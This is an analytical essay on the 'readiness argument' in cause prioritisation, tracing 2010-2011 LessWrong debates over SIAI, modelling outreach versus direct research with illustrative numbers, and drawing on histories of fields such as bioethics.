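# Must Society Be Ready First? Humanitarian Problems, Existential Risk and the Readiness Argument

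## What is the readiness argument, and who has made it?

A person who wants to do good with a donation or a career has to choose among problems. A donation to a malaria charity buys bed nets, which protect people alive today from a disease that doctors already understand. The same money could fund research on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A donor can count the nets, but nobody can count the extinctions that a research institute has prevented, and most people would find it stranger to donate to the institute.

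Malaria, extreme poverty and hunger are conventional humanitarian problems, meaning that they involve widely recognised present suffering. Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing problems to find where a given person's effort or money does the most good. The comparison depends on marginal contribution, which is the difference one more person or dollar makes, given what everyone else is doing. A problem's size is therefore a weak guide, because a vast problem can be a poor place for the next dollar if nobody knows how to spend it well.

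*The case for reducing existential risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts survival first because only a civilisation that continues to exist can go on to deal with poverty and bad government. The readiness argument holds that conventional problems should come first and existential risk should wait, because society is not ready. Readiness means how far a society is willing and able to take a problem seriously, fund work on it and act on the results. The essay accepts, as the readiness argument does, that many people do not think humanity's future is at risk.

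Disagreement about readiness is easy to confuse with disagreement about whether future people matter. In an edited email exchange, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky (2014) revisited an older dispute about malaria nets and AI research. Holden Karnofsky helped found GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence of impact, and Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the AI charity on the other side of the dispute. Karnofsky wrote a short dialogue showing how the dispute had felt to him around 2009. In it, GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives, and the other party declines to follow its recommendations because future people have value. Karnofsky agrees that they do, and the other party asks why he isn't recommending work on existential risk, then. Two people can agree about the value of future lives and still give to different causes because they disagree about what the money would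 achieve. The readiness argument offers one reason why money for existential risk might achieve little for now.

### The dispute of 2010 and 2011

The argument developed on LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality, in the summer of 2010. The dispute was about a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI hoped to work out the theory of "Friendly AI", an AI with goals that would make it safe for humanity, before anyone built a powerful AI without such goals. SIAI's most persistent critic on the forum was Jonah Sinick, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, who wrote under the name multifoliaterose.

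Sinick started from *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, a 2010 LessWrong post by a writer called Roko, who borrowed an argument from political economy. Roko argued that someone who gives heavily to an efficient charity takes time and money from a few people close by (friends, partners, children) and spreads the benefit thinly over billions of strangers. The people close by notice and retaliate, while the strangers don't notice the benefit. Roko added that the most efficient charities also look weird, which lowers the giver's status further, and he reported pressure from his own family and friends.

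A commenter objected that ordinary charity attracts no such punishment. Nobody loses friends over a donation to Stop TB or VillageReach, two health charities that GiveWell then recommended. The trouble seemed to come from futurist causes that a donor's friends and relations do not understand. Sinick agreed, called this a major reason for his doubts about SIAI, and set out an argument in four steps:

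1. Existential risk charities need good researchers and donors if they are to do a good job.
2. To attract such people, public interest in existential risk, and concern about it, must grow substantially.
3. The most important task for an existential risk charity at present is therefore to raise that interest and concern.
4. SIAI seems poorly suited to this task and may be lowering the prestige of the whole subject.

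Sinick ranked outreach above direct work on existential risk. Outreach aims to make the public, experts or officials take existential risk seriously, while direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed explicitly at reducing an existential risk. His steps don't mention malaria nets. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which he supported informally. He thought it plausible that social pressure made Roko's own work harder and kept away other people with similar interests who could not bear it. He had no count of the researchers the field had lost.

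Asked what evidence he had that people could ever take existential risk seriously, Sinick replied that there was nothing intrinsically weird about the idea that some things could cause human extinction and that some people should study them. He thought research on general AI had a bad name because of a history of false alarms, and that SIAI might raise another. He hoped that researchers on existential risk could one day have a status similar to that of physicists, and he proposed to get there gradually. The first step was to raise public interest in making the world a better place, which would lead a small percentage of the people it reached to fund or study existential risk. The next steps were to interest the educated public, by which he meant the sort of people who read semi-scholarly books, and then established scientific experts. He warned that an organisation had to avoid any appearance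 of cultishness with these last two groups.

In August, Sinick turned from the general argument to SIAI's conduct. He claimed that a listener who finds one of a speaker's statements incredible tends to give less credence to everything else connected with that speaker, including the speaker's cause. Yudkowsky had made some grand remarks about his own importance to the planet's survival, and Sinick said that most of the capable people he had met in graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. He therefore thought at the time that donating to SIAI slightly increased existential risk. Sinick's evidence came from his own acquaintances. Commenters who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing reported the opposite experience, but neither group was a representative sample.

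*Transparency and Accountability*, the last post in that series, appeared on 21 August. Sinick argued that donors interested in existential risk should put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor picks a recipient, and wait for an organisation that was open about its work. The original version also recommended VillageReach and Stop TB over SIAI. One commenter found this baffling, arguing that if SIAI did harm, even burning the money would be better than giving it to SIAI, and that the donor's real alternatives were other ways of working on existential risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sinick agreed that these points were fair and removed the two health charities from the post. He also promised to give SIAI $2,000 in a year if GiveWell had by then given it a two-star rating for donors interested in existential risk. Someone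 replying on SIAI's behalf welcomed the idea but pointed out that GiveWell had no objective method for judging such work, and that SIAI had no direct one either.

In a February 2011 interview, GiveWell (2011) told SIAI that it accepted the danger from an unfriendly AI and the enormous value of a friendly one. It still wanted to know whether to class SIAI as a "hold", in which case existing donors would keep giving, or a "sell". SIAI said it was still laying basic groundwork for a project that could later cost several million dollars a year. GiveWell's doubts in that exchange were about SIAI's plans and its use for money, and it did not raise the state of public opinion.

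Sinick first used the word "ready" on 27 February 2011, in a post collecting considerations against a short-term or explicit focus on existential risk. Most of them did not concern the public. He wrote that forecasts more than a few decades out are unreliable, that small errors multiply when someone estimates a long chain of probabilities, and that a very large stake does not excuse a badly run charity. He raised readiness when discussing how charitable effort is distributed. He suggested that the philanthropic world might already be roughly efficient, given the people and institutions that exist. Society is rigid, he argued, and the prospects of advocacy for a cause depend in some measure on "whether society is ready for it". He added that loyalty to a fringe cause may wear its supporters down until they can no longer pursue it well.

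Sinick said in the same post that he was still undecided after six months of going back and forth. In the comments he admitted that his intuition still favoured a focus on existential risk. One commenter doubted that the subject was as disreputable as Sinick supposed, since the economist Martin Weitzman, the judge Richard Posner and the philosopher John Leslie had all treated AI as a serious risk in print. Sinick agreed that these examples were relevant but said that an interest in AI risk still marked a person as odd.

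He later softened the criticism. In comments that LessWrong collects as *All of multifoliaterose's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that academia has an unusually strong norm of modesty, and that he had been off-base to the extent that he judged SIAI by it. In February 2014 he added notes to the August posts saying that their criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was by then.

### The replies

Several of Sinick's opponents agreed that society was not ready but denied that it would become so. One compared the public to an animal that learns only from reward and punishment, arguing that people do not believe conclusions based on long chains of reasoning until the event happens. Physics earned its standing through startling predictions that came true and proved useful, but a warning about extinction cannot earn trust that way, because nobody would be left to persuade if it came true. The same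 commenter expected little from scientists, since academia rewards findings much more for being true than for being important. In the commenter's view, expanding the field from a few academics at Oxford to thousands of researchers would be quite slow even with heavy spending, and extremely slow without any.

If this pessimism is right, it damages Sinick's plan more than SIAI, because a charity that waits for public concern would wait forever, while one that starts with a handful of people loses little by starting now. But there was no more evidence for the pessimism than for Sinick's hope. Other participants noted that people seemed to listen to warnings about global warming, and one suggested hiring a marketing firm, arguing that the tobacco industry had bought public opinion for a few tens of millions of dollars. The best correction came from a participant who pointed out that mainstream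 researchers already studied nuclear war and asteroid impacts, so perhaps only the risk from AI was outside respectable science. If so, readiness varies from one risk to another, and the claim that society is not ready for existential risk is too broad to be true or false.

Another reply questioned whose readiness counts. Sinick had said elsewhere on the forum that governments neglected these problems partly because the public did not demand action, and that this might change. A commenter thought it more likely that rich individuals would see the benefits long before the public did. Sinick accepted that there would be a gap, but said it might be short compared with the time needed to build a general AI. At least on funding, existing evidence supported the commenter's view. One or two convinced donors can fund a small institute while everyone else remains indifferent, and the Future of Humanity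 Institute already lived mostly on donations, chiefly from one man, James Martin. These donations freed its staff to study topics that ordinary grants did not reward.

Researchers are a harder case for this reply, because a rich patron cannot make a subject respectable by paying for it. Sinick worried about gifted people who care what their colleagues think of them. A defender of SIAI answered that the charity believed it already had enough researchers for its particular problem, and enough income that it didn't need to court the general public. Others doubted that it had more than a few people capable of original work. A newcomer to the forum asked why the layperson's opinion should matter when a small circle of computer and cognitive scientists would be handling the problem. A reply listed funding agencies, legislators, technology companies, investors, military decision-makers and young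 people choosing a career. The list omits "the public" in the ordinary sense, since society can be ready where decisions get made without being ready everywhere else.

One commenter used Sinick's emphasis on outreach to defend SIAI, arguing that most of its present worth lay in drawing attention to the problem. Its existence let capable people discover a question they would probably not have found alone, and showed them that others took it seriously, which made it easier to give it their own time. On this account, a small group with few results is already useful if it brings in people who will later produce some. Sinick replied that publicity could also be bad, and that SIAI had probably reached nearly all of the particular kind of people it appealed to.

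He later conceded more on this point than on any other. He wrote that Yudkowsky's writings had high value if they had made even "a handful of people" seriously interested in reducing existential risk who would not otherwise have been, and his own conversations made it plausible to him that they had. This is in some tension with step 2 of his argument from the previous summer, because a handful of recruits is far less than a substantial growth in public concern.

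Michael Vassar, who ran SIAI at the time, seems to have gone further. Sinick reported, cautioning that he might have misunderstood, that Vassar thought anyone put off by Yudkowsky's manner was too irrational to be worth recruiting. A commenter objected that people with a lot of money are often not very rational, and that another hundred million dollars for existential risk would make the world safer even if much of it went to the less likely dangers. The objection seems right, and accepting it doesn't require anyone to wait.

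### Three claims of different strength

Participants shifted between claims that need to be treated separately. The mildest is that readiness helps, because work on existential risk goes better when more people respect, fund and join it. Hardly anyone in the dispute denied this, though Sinick attributed a contrary position to Vassar. The claim justifies putting some effort into outreach and avoiding needless offence, and it is compatible with starting research immediately.

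A stronger claim is that readiness is necessary, so that work done before society is ready achieves nothing or almost nothing. One clear case of good research under public indifference would refute this claim, but no number of such cases would refute the claim that readiness helps. Sinick's step 2 reads like the stronger claim, applied to the supply of researchers and donors, because it uses the word "must", but his February 2011 wording, "in some measure", does not. It would be unfair to hold him to the stronger reading, since he was thinking aloud in forum comments and called himself undecided.

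The strongest claim is that conventional problems must come first. Sinick did not make this claim. He gave his own money to charities that GiveWell recommended, and he thought that better lives and steadier politics might lower existential risk indirectly. For a time he also ranked health charities in poor countries above SIAI, but his reason was the quality of SIAI, the only existential risk organisation on offer. He wrote in *Transparency and Accountability* that reducing existential risk is "ultimately more important than developing world aid", and he said in another thread that a highly accountable existential risk charity would definitely beat a developing-world charity at the margin. He also promised $2,000 to SIAI if it received a good rating, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had believed that existential risk had to wait.

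Nobody in the long discussion under Roko's post made the claim about order either. The clearest version comes from a reader's comment on the GiveWell blog (2010), written by the middle of that August. The reader wanted charities that deal with present woes to take on the prevention of future dangers more explicitly, because "solving those woes is probably the best way to prevent future problems". The reader reached the conclusion of the readiness argument on the ground that relief prevents later disasters, without using the argument's main premise about what society is prepared to believe. A "Jonah S.", very probably Sinick, joined the thread within a day or so and sided with a commenter who warned that a charity trying to reduce existential risk might instead bring about the end of life.

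One person on LessWrong wrote that work on existential risk "is for dessert", because society was failing at so many things that are easier to see. For example, the United States had spent a trillion dollars on wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that could have gone to science and medicine. If the world had solved its more visible problems, according to the exchange, one could have some confidence that it would at least consider Friendly AI. This is a claim about society's readiness, with unsolved easy problems as evidence that it will not manage a hard one. It does not follow that a particular donor should fund work on the easy problems. Friendly AI was also described in the exchange as the single most important problem.

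GiveWell later made a more careful case for conventional charity. It argued that even people who think the far future outweighs everything else have good reason to consider help that is tangible and fairly certain to work, and to count its flow-through effects, meaning the indirect, later consequences beyond the benefit to those first helped. This argument would hold even if the whole world were eager to fund research on extinction. At the same time, GiveWell was investigating the reduction of global catastrophic risks as a promising area for philanthropists.

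The full readiness argument therefore combines Sinick's premise that researchers and donors follow public concern with the preference for addressing present problems expressed by the reader on GiveWell's blog. To connect the two, it needs a further premise that while society remains unready, conventional humanitarian work is the best thing a person can do, either because it makes society readier or because nothing else would be useful yet.

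## Does "society is not ready" imply "work on conventional problems first"?

Someone who believes that the public is indifferent to extinction, and that nobody can reduce the risk much until this changes, still has to decide what to do with a career or a donation. She could campaign for public concern, do research and keep it until people want it, save her money, or pay for bed nets. Concluding that she should pay for bed nets requires four further premises, which the people who made parts of the readiness argument in 2010 and 2011 mostly left unstated.

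### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reducing existential risk requires readiness.
2. Society is not ready.
3. Humanitarian work raises readiness.
4. Humanitarian work raises readiness more than outreach does, or anything else the same person could do.
5. One person's share of that work makes a difference worth counting.
6. Delaying work on existential risk costs less than the added readiness gains.

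The conclusion is that someone who wants to reduce existential risk should begin with conventional humanitarian problems. Premises 1 and 2 describe an obstacle, but the recommendation comes from premises 3 to 6 and fails if any one of them is missing.

If premise 3 is false, humanitarian work does not make society readier. Bed nets could save many children without changing anyone's opinion about engineered pathogens. A donor might still buy them for the children's sake, but her reason would have nothing to do with public opinion. The argument also needs premise 4, because other work might raise readiness more than humanitarian work does. If a year of outreach raises readiness more than a year of famine relief, someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 should do outreach.

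Premise 5 matters because readiness is a property of a whole society. Rising living standards might make a country more far-sighted over two generations, but one more donor makes too little difference to notice. Premise 6 is about timing. If society needs thirty years to become ready and an engineered pandemic arrives in ten, waiting would be a mistake even if every other premise were true.

A shorter version of the argument avoids premises 3 and 4. It holds that nothing a person does about existential risk has any effect while society is unready, so she may as well relieve suffering, which is good in itself. This version needs a much stronger first premise, because outreach, training and saving would have to be useless too, not just research. Saving is especially hard to dismiss, since a donor can set money aside until society is ready. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of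 Humanity Institute, noted that money, influence and committed supporters hold their value well over time because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter most.

All six premises are at least partly empirical. Premise 1 also depends on what "requires" means. Premise 6 has an ethical component, because it requires weighing the people whom relief helps in the meantime against a change in the risk to everyone who might live later. Premise 2 is probably the easiest to check, with surveys and budgets. Premise 4 is the hardest, since it compares the effects of several kinds of work on something that nobody measures well, and it had the least support in the original dispute. The reader on GiveWell's blog wrote that solving present woes was probably the best way to prevent future ones, but did not compare it with any other way.

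### Four confusions about being ready

Premise 1 sounds most convincing as a claim about success. A vaccine can't stop an epidemic if people refuse to take it. But a few biologists and one funder can start developing the vaccine, and it would be odd to tell them to wait until the public had agreed to take something that didn't exist yet. Public acceptance can therefore be necessary for success without being necessary for starting. The case for waiting requires it to be necessary for starting, but most of the reasons people give for waiting support only the claim that it is necessary for success. Whether specialised researchers have made progress without public interest is a historical question.

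Some projects have stages that can't overlap. Ord's example is a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He was unsure how much earlier this should make research on existential risk. Where it does apply, the early stages needn't wait for the public consent that the final stage depends on, and the people working on them have reason to hurry if many stages must follow.

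The argument also confuses present readiness with future readiness. Research does not affect a risk until somebody uses it, which may be decades after the researchers finish, so its value depends on whether society is ready then. "Society is not ready" normally describes the present. To justify waiting, one would have to predict that society will still be unready when the results are finished, or that the results will lose their value before they can be used. Readiness can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with campaigning. One LessWrong participant, discussing protests about AI, doubted that small early protests achieve much and thought they might even make people slightly more resistant to the message, but also thought that an organisation built beforehand would be very valuable if some incident suddenly made the danger vivid.

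People also infer what one more person should do from what society should do. In the LessWrong thread *The mind-killer*, a participant suggested that the best way to reduce existential risk might not be to work on it, because everyone would starve if every farmer left to study AI. That is a good reason for a society not to send all its farmers, but it doesn't show that any one farmer should stay, since a single absence would barely change the harvest. The participant's better example was a programmer who writes billing software for health insurers. Her best contribution may be to carry on, because such work helps create the wealth that supports specialists in risk. Whether it is depends on her talents and on who else could do each job. Sinick guessed from his knowledge of pure mathematics that researchers on Friendly AI would differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude. If so, advice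 that suits most people could be badly wrong for a few of them.

The readiness argument looks better than it is if we confuse how humanity should divide its total effort with where one more person should work. Perhaps humanity as a whole should put more effort into reducing hunger than into preventing extinction. But if it already does so by a wide margin, the next person may still do more good by working to prevent extinction.

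Finally, a society can be more or less ready. Some decisions, such as a vote in a legislature, have thresholds, but support generally comes in degrees. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave an example with a population of about a billion people whose attitudes to a cause follow a bell curve. If the cause catches on only among people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average, the movement has 72,000 members. Lowering the bar to 3.7 adds another 35,000. Each person in this example has a threshold, but the size of the movement still rises by degrees, and steeply. A society can therefore be ready to staff a research institute even when it is far from ready to sign a treaty.

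### If readiness is the bottleneck

If premises 1 and 2 are true in whatever sense the argument needs, and a lack of readiness holds back everything else, the direct inference is to work on readiness. Sinick drew this inference himself in 2010, when he called raising public interest and concern the most important task for an existential risk charity.

The benefit of such work could be large. Cotton-Barratt imagined a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten members a day and will level off at 100,000. If ten extra recruits bring the whole process forward by a day, the movement gains a day's work from each of the 90,000 people who have yet to join, or about 250 years of work by one person. Each recruit is then worth about 25 years of direct work. This figure depends heavily on the movement's final size, falling to 2.5 years if growth stops at 20,000 members and rising to 2,500 years if it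 reaches ten million. Cotton-Barratt also warned that simply counting recruits probably overstates the benefit, because a campaign seldom speeds up every part of the process equally.

His main example of a cause was global poverty, and even there he thought most people might achieve more at the margin by building support than by adding to relief work. If extra relief work is not the best way to build a movement against poverty, it is probably not the best way to build one against extinction either.

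Cotton-Barratt argued that a shortage of credible direct work was limiting interest in existential risk. Poverty did not have this problem, because charities could already point to well-tested ways of relieving it. One of the most valuable ways to attract attention to existential risk was therefore to do research that clearly helped, and to set an agenda for more of it. Ord generally preferred to leave specific research until later, but he made a similar exception because some early research might earn the academic credibility that brings in many more researchers. Someone who believes that readiness comes first may therefore end up doing direct work to help bring it about.

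Premise 4 holds only if humanitarian work beats all of these options. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives a general reason to doubt that it does. In its opening example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener says that she cares mainly about human welfare, he claims that the opera is best for that too. The two goals may well be correlated, as running fast and throwing far are, but the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance also plays a part, because many options are nearly as good for the arts as the best one, and one of them will probably be better for welfare.

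One of the essay's examples is the claim that global poverty charities are best even for the far future, an argument its author admits to having made. The author adds that a biased person can still be right. It is also less surprising for one option to rank first on two measures when there are few options or the measures are very closely related.

The essay also raises an objection to the readiness argument that is harder to answer, which is that someone who supports humanitarian work for its effect on readiness should choose the work that affects readiness most. This might be secondary education, peacekeeping or something else, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be whatever saves the most lives per dollar. People who make such arguments usually recommend the same charities they did before.

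One reply is that when a goal is very hard to measure, as readiness is, aiming at something correlated with it can work better than aiming at it directly. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, another Forum post, argues that it would not be surprising if the best work for the far future and the best work for people alive in the near future turned out to be the same. But its author described the post as vague musings and did not claim that the two do coincide, which would have taken more time and data. The post therefore removes a reason for suspicion but gives premise 4 no positive support.

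The philosopher Peter Singer (2021) made a more modest and more easily defended claim in *The Hinge of History*. He thought that if the present is a decisive time for humanity, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to help as almost anything else. On that view, humanitarian work only has to come close to the alternatives, because the present suffering it relieves then decides the matter. This is probably the best replacement for premise 4, but it is still an empirical claim, and one reader on the Forum found it extremely unlikely that work on poverty reduces existential risk as much as work designed to do so.

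The comments under Sinick's February 2011 post contain a similar disagreement about education. One participant thought that a charity with no explicit interest in existential risk might, by educating people, reduce it more than SIAI did. They conceded that a charity trying to reduce existential risk should normally do better than one that does so by accident, but thought that a large difference in competence could reverse this. That seems fair, and it means that whether premise 4 holds depends on the particular organisations.

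### A model with invented numbers

Some arithmetic makes the comparison easier to follow. All the numbers here are invented, and they only illustrate how the premises fit together.

Let E be the stock of usable research on some risk, R be society's readiness on a scale from 0 to 1, and V = E × R be the value of the research. This formula is generous to premise 1, because it implies that research has no value when R is 0. At the start, E is 1,000 and R is 0.2, so V is 200. A person can spend the next year on one of three things. Direct work adds 10 to E, outreach adds 0.001 to R, and humanitarian work adds 0.0001 to R.

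| One year of | Gain in V if E = 1,000 | Gain in V if E = 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct work | 2 | 2 |
| Outreach | 1 | 30 |
| Humanitarian work | 0.1 | 3 |

Direct work gains 10 × 0.2 = 2 regardless of how much research already exists. A rise in readiness makes all the existing research, E, more useful, so the value of that rise grows with E. When E is 30,000 units, even humanitarian work achieves more than another year of research.

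If a year of direct work adds *a* to E, a year of outreach adds *b* to R, and a year of humanitarian work adds *c* to R, the gains are *a*R, *b*E and *c*E, respectively. Two options break even when their gains are equal.

- Outreach beats direct work when E/R is greater than *a*/*b*, which is 10,000 here. At R = 0.2, that means an E above 2,000.
- Humanitarian work beats direct work when E/R is greater than *a*/*c*, which is 100,000. At R = 0.2, that means an E above 20,000.
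- Humanitarian work beats outreach when *c* is greater than *b*, whatever E and R are.

The readiness argument is correct that low readiness counts against direct work. If R is only 0.005 and E is 1,000, a year of direct work gains 0.05, less than the 0.1 gained from a year of humanitarian work. But a year of outreach gains 1. As long as outreach is the better way to raise R, no combination of E and R makes humanitarian work the best option.

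Sinick's version of the argument was about recruiting researchers, which the model so far leaves out. If a year of outreach also persuades one person to do a year of research, it gains a further 2, for a total of 3 at the starting point, and overtakes direct work. Humanitarian work might bring in researchers too, but to beat outreach through recruitment it would have to bring in more of them. The model can also include Cotton-Barratt's point about credible research. If a year of direct work also adds 0.0005 to R by showing that the field can produce something, it gains about 2.5 when E is 1,000 and about 17 when E is 30,000.

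The gaps in the table are fairly modest. At the starting point, direct work is 20 times as good as humanitarian work, far below the astronomical ratios that people reach by assuming that relief does nothing for the future. A LessWrong participant conceded that the difference shrinks greatly if saving lives reduces existential risk even a little. A factor of 20 can also disappear if a person is unusually good at humanitarian work and poor at direct work.

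The figures in the table apply if people use the research at today's level of readiness. If the research instead remains useful until R reaches 0.8 and people use it then, today's low readiness delays its benefit without reducing it. With the rest of the stock still at 1,000, a year of direct work done now would gain 10 × 0.8 = 8, while a year of outreach would still gain 1 and a year of humanitarian work 0.1, if their effects on R last.

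Research can go out of date. If only a fraction *s* of it is still useful when R reaches 0.8, direct work gains 8*s*. This is less than outreach gains when *s* is below 1/8, and less than humanitarian work gains only when *s* is below 1/80. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate work others would have done anyway. If *s* were exactly a tenth, direct work would gain 0.8, slightly less than outreach and eight times as much as humanitarian work.

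A threshold also changes the results. Suppose readiness counts as zero until R reaches 0.5. At R = 0.2, a year of direct work gains nothing for now, but this is no reason to do humanitarian work first, because a year of that only raises R to 0.2001 and gains nothing either. A year of outreach only raises R to 0.201. Getting to 0.5 takes 300 years of one person's outreach, or 3,000 years of one person's humanitarian work, and V then jumps from zero to 500. If all contributors share the credit equally, each year of outreach gets about 1.7 and each year of humanitarian work about 0.17. If research stays useful until R reaches 0.5, a year of direct work done below the threshold adds 5 once other people have raised R that far.

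So a strict threshold gives premise 1 its strongest reading but makes premise 5 harder to defend. In this case, one person's year of relief achieves nothing unless thousands of others make the same choice or R is already close to 0.5.

The model also shows why needing two things doesn't determine which should come first. Suppose 200 people each give one year before anybody uses the research. If they all do research, V ends at 3,000 × 0.2 = 600. If they all do outreach, it ends at 1,000 × 0.4 = 400. The best split is 150 people on research and 50 on outreach, which gives 2,500 × 0.25 = 625. Either group can go first with the same result, provided that the research stays useful and the gain in readiness lasts.

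### When waiting would be right

The readiness argument gets much stronger if early work can do harm, whereas the model has so far assumed that outreach always helps a little. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick complained that SIAI's grand claims were putting people off the cause, and added that this can happen even if the claims are true. The damage then spreads to people who never heard the claims, because they avoid the subject for fear of looking like believers. One newcomer who commented on the post was already convinced that technological risks deserved far more attention, but said that things in the LessWrong community kept setting off red flags.

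Cotton-Barratt showed how a campaign can look successful while doing this kind of damage. He imagined a movement of 10,000 people that is growing by ten a day towards a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 recruits at once, a month's growth, but permanently puts off 1% of the people who might have joined. The stunt seems worthwhile because 1% of the current movement is only 100 people, but at full size it is 10,000. Over the twenty years after the movement stops growing, the lost work comes to more than twice what the stunt gained.

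Established experts can make things worse for a cause with a bad name. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) studied the early growth of several fields, including cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. For cryonics, he relied on a history by a cryonicist, who may have been biased. According to this history, established cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also amended their professional societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. If this account is accurate, the hostility hindered the cryonicists' practical work as well as their publicity.

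Research stored until society is ready for it may be forgotten. A small institute can close before anyone wants its results, and the people who understood them take other jobs.

With these effects in the model, humanitarian work can come first. Outreach that lowers R by 0.001 loses 1 when E is 1,000, and 30 when E is 30,000. Suppose that nobody can store the research, and that a year of direct work adds 10 to E but attracts ridicule that lowers R by 0.003. At the starting point, the direct work gains 2 and loses about 3. Humanitarian work still gains 0.1, so it is the best of the three options, and someone who cares only about existential risk should choose it for now. Premise 6 also becomes easier to accept, because the work they postpone would have made matters worse.

 

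Logic alone can't rule this argument out, but it holds only if outreach does harm almost no matter who does it, and research attracts ridicule even when researchers work quietly. Its defenders must also explain why the person shouldn't save her money until the danger of a backlash has passed. Stories of backlash show that some advocacy does harm, which is a good reason to do advocacy differently. Cotton-Barratt concluded that a young movement should usually care more about being liked than about being noticed, and should avoid needless controversy.

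Sinick proposed a similar remedy in 2010. He noted that Carl Shulman, another participant, thought SIAI had done the cause more good than harm overall. Sinick wrote that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to withhold their money and tell SIAI they would fund it once it required its staff to take care over claims that outsiders would find incredible. The money would then still go to work on existential risk.

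## Can specialised research be done before the public cares?

A new research subject needs fairly little at the start. It needs a few people who can make progress on it and who have funding or enough free time. They also need colleagues outside their group who can tell good work from bad, because a group that only judges itself may spend years on a mistake. Some subjects need official permission as well.

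Public opinion affects some of these needs more than others. A patron can replace public money, and checking a proof takes only a handful of people who understand it. Public opinion has more effect on the supply of able people, because many of them care about their standing, as Sinick feared. It has even more effect on permission when an experiment takes place outdoors.

Some participants in the 2010 dispute doubted that money was needed either. In the comments on *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, a programmer who went to his office once a week argued that Yudkowsky could have done his research around a day job, as Einstein did at the patent office. Yudkowsky replied that he could not do justice to two jobs. The programmer also compared Friendly AI to flight at the stage when a hobbyist could build the first flying machine, long before anyone could build an airliner. Wei Dai, whom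 the programmer had cited as a productive amateur, answered that he only worked on philosophical questions that happened to be relevant, and that he would want a paid team and a building if he were trying to build a Friendly AI. Both may have been right, since amateurs can begin research that only salaried people can complete.

### Small teams and unequal output

The best-known study of small research teams is *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For each paper, they asked whether later authors cited it alone or together with the earlier work in its reference list. A paper that people cite alone has, in a sense, replaced its sources. The measure is

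D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. D runs from −1 to 1. A paper with *a* = 60, *b* = 20 and *c* = 20 scores 0.4.

Smaller teams tended to score higher, while larger teams tended to develop ideas that were already popular. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it isn't just due to original people preferring to work alone. Small teams' work also took longer to attract attention, if it ever did.

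This is weaker support for early research than it looks. A team of three physicists has thousands of other physicists who can read its papers and catch its errors, while SIAI's small team in 2010 had hardly any field around it. D also measures only how people cite, and later papers can cite a paper instead of its sources even if it is wrong.

Research output is also very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. If that rule holds exactly, about 61% of authors write a single paper. If nobody writes more than 100, the roughly 6% who write at least ten produce about 45% of all papers.

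John Ioannidis, Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans (2014) found something similar in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*. Of some 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1% published every year. Those scientists had their names on 41.7% of all papers and on 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Some of them ran large laboratories and shared credit for their juniors' work, so the figures overstate their individual contributions.

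Even if a few people do most of the work in a field, it needs the right few, and they are hard to find in a small pool. Under Lotka's rule, the most productive author in a random group of ten would typically have about nine papers, and in a group of 100, nearly 90. The top author's output grows almost in proportion to the size of the group, up to the limit of what one person can do.

Sinick made an informal version of this argument in 2010. He suspected that SIAI's researchers were not near the top of the range of ability, because the most talented people are rare and very few people were thinking about the problem. But the early members of a field are not a random sample. They found an obscure question on their own and thought it worth their time, which may be a sign of unusual ability or just of unusual interests.

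### How other young fields grew

Histories of particular fields give a better idea of how much a small group can do without wide support. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for fields that resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and had usable histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, and warned that his impressions of the others were more likely to be wrong. He mainly concluded that the obvious methods of growing a field, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work.

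In the United States, doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics until the 1960s. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers began to study them full-time. Money from the Rockefeller family and its foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions wanted experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already done enough work to fill the role.

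The results reached ordinary medical training quickly. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated the early funding at $10 million to $20 million and thought the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he said this was hard to know.

Bioethics therefore shows that outsiders can build a field while the established profession neglects it, but the scandals had already created a demand for answers, so it does not show that they can do so while everyone is indifferent. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had the same disruptive inventions. But European medical societies had kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-rank. So American funders seem to have had an opening that money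 alone would not have given them.

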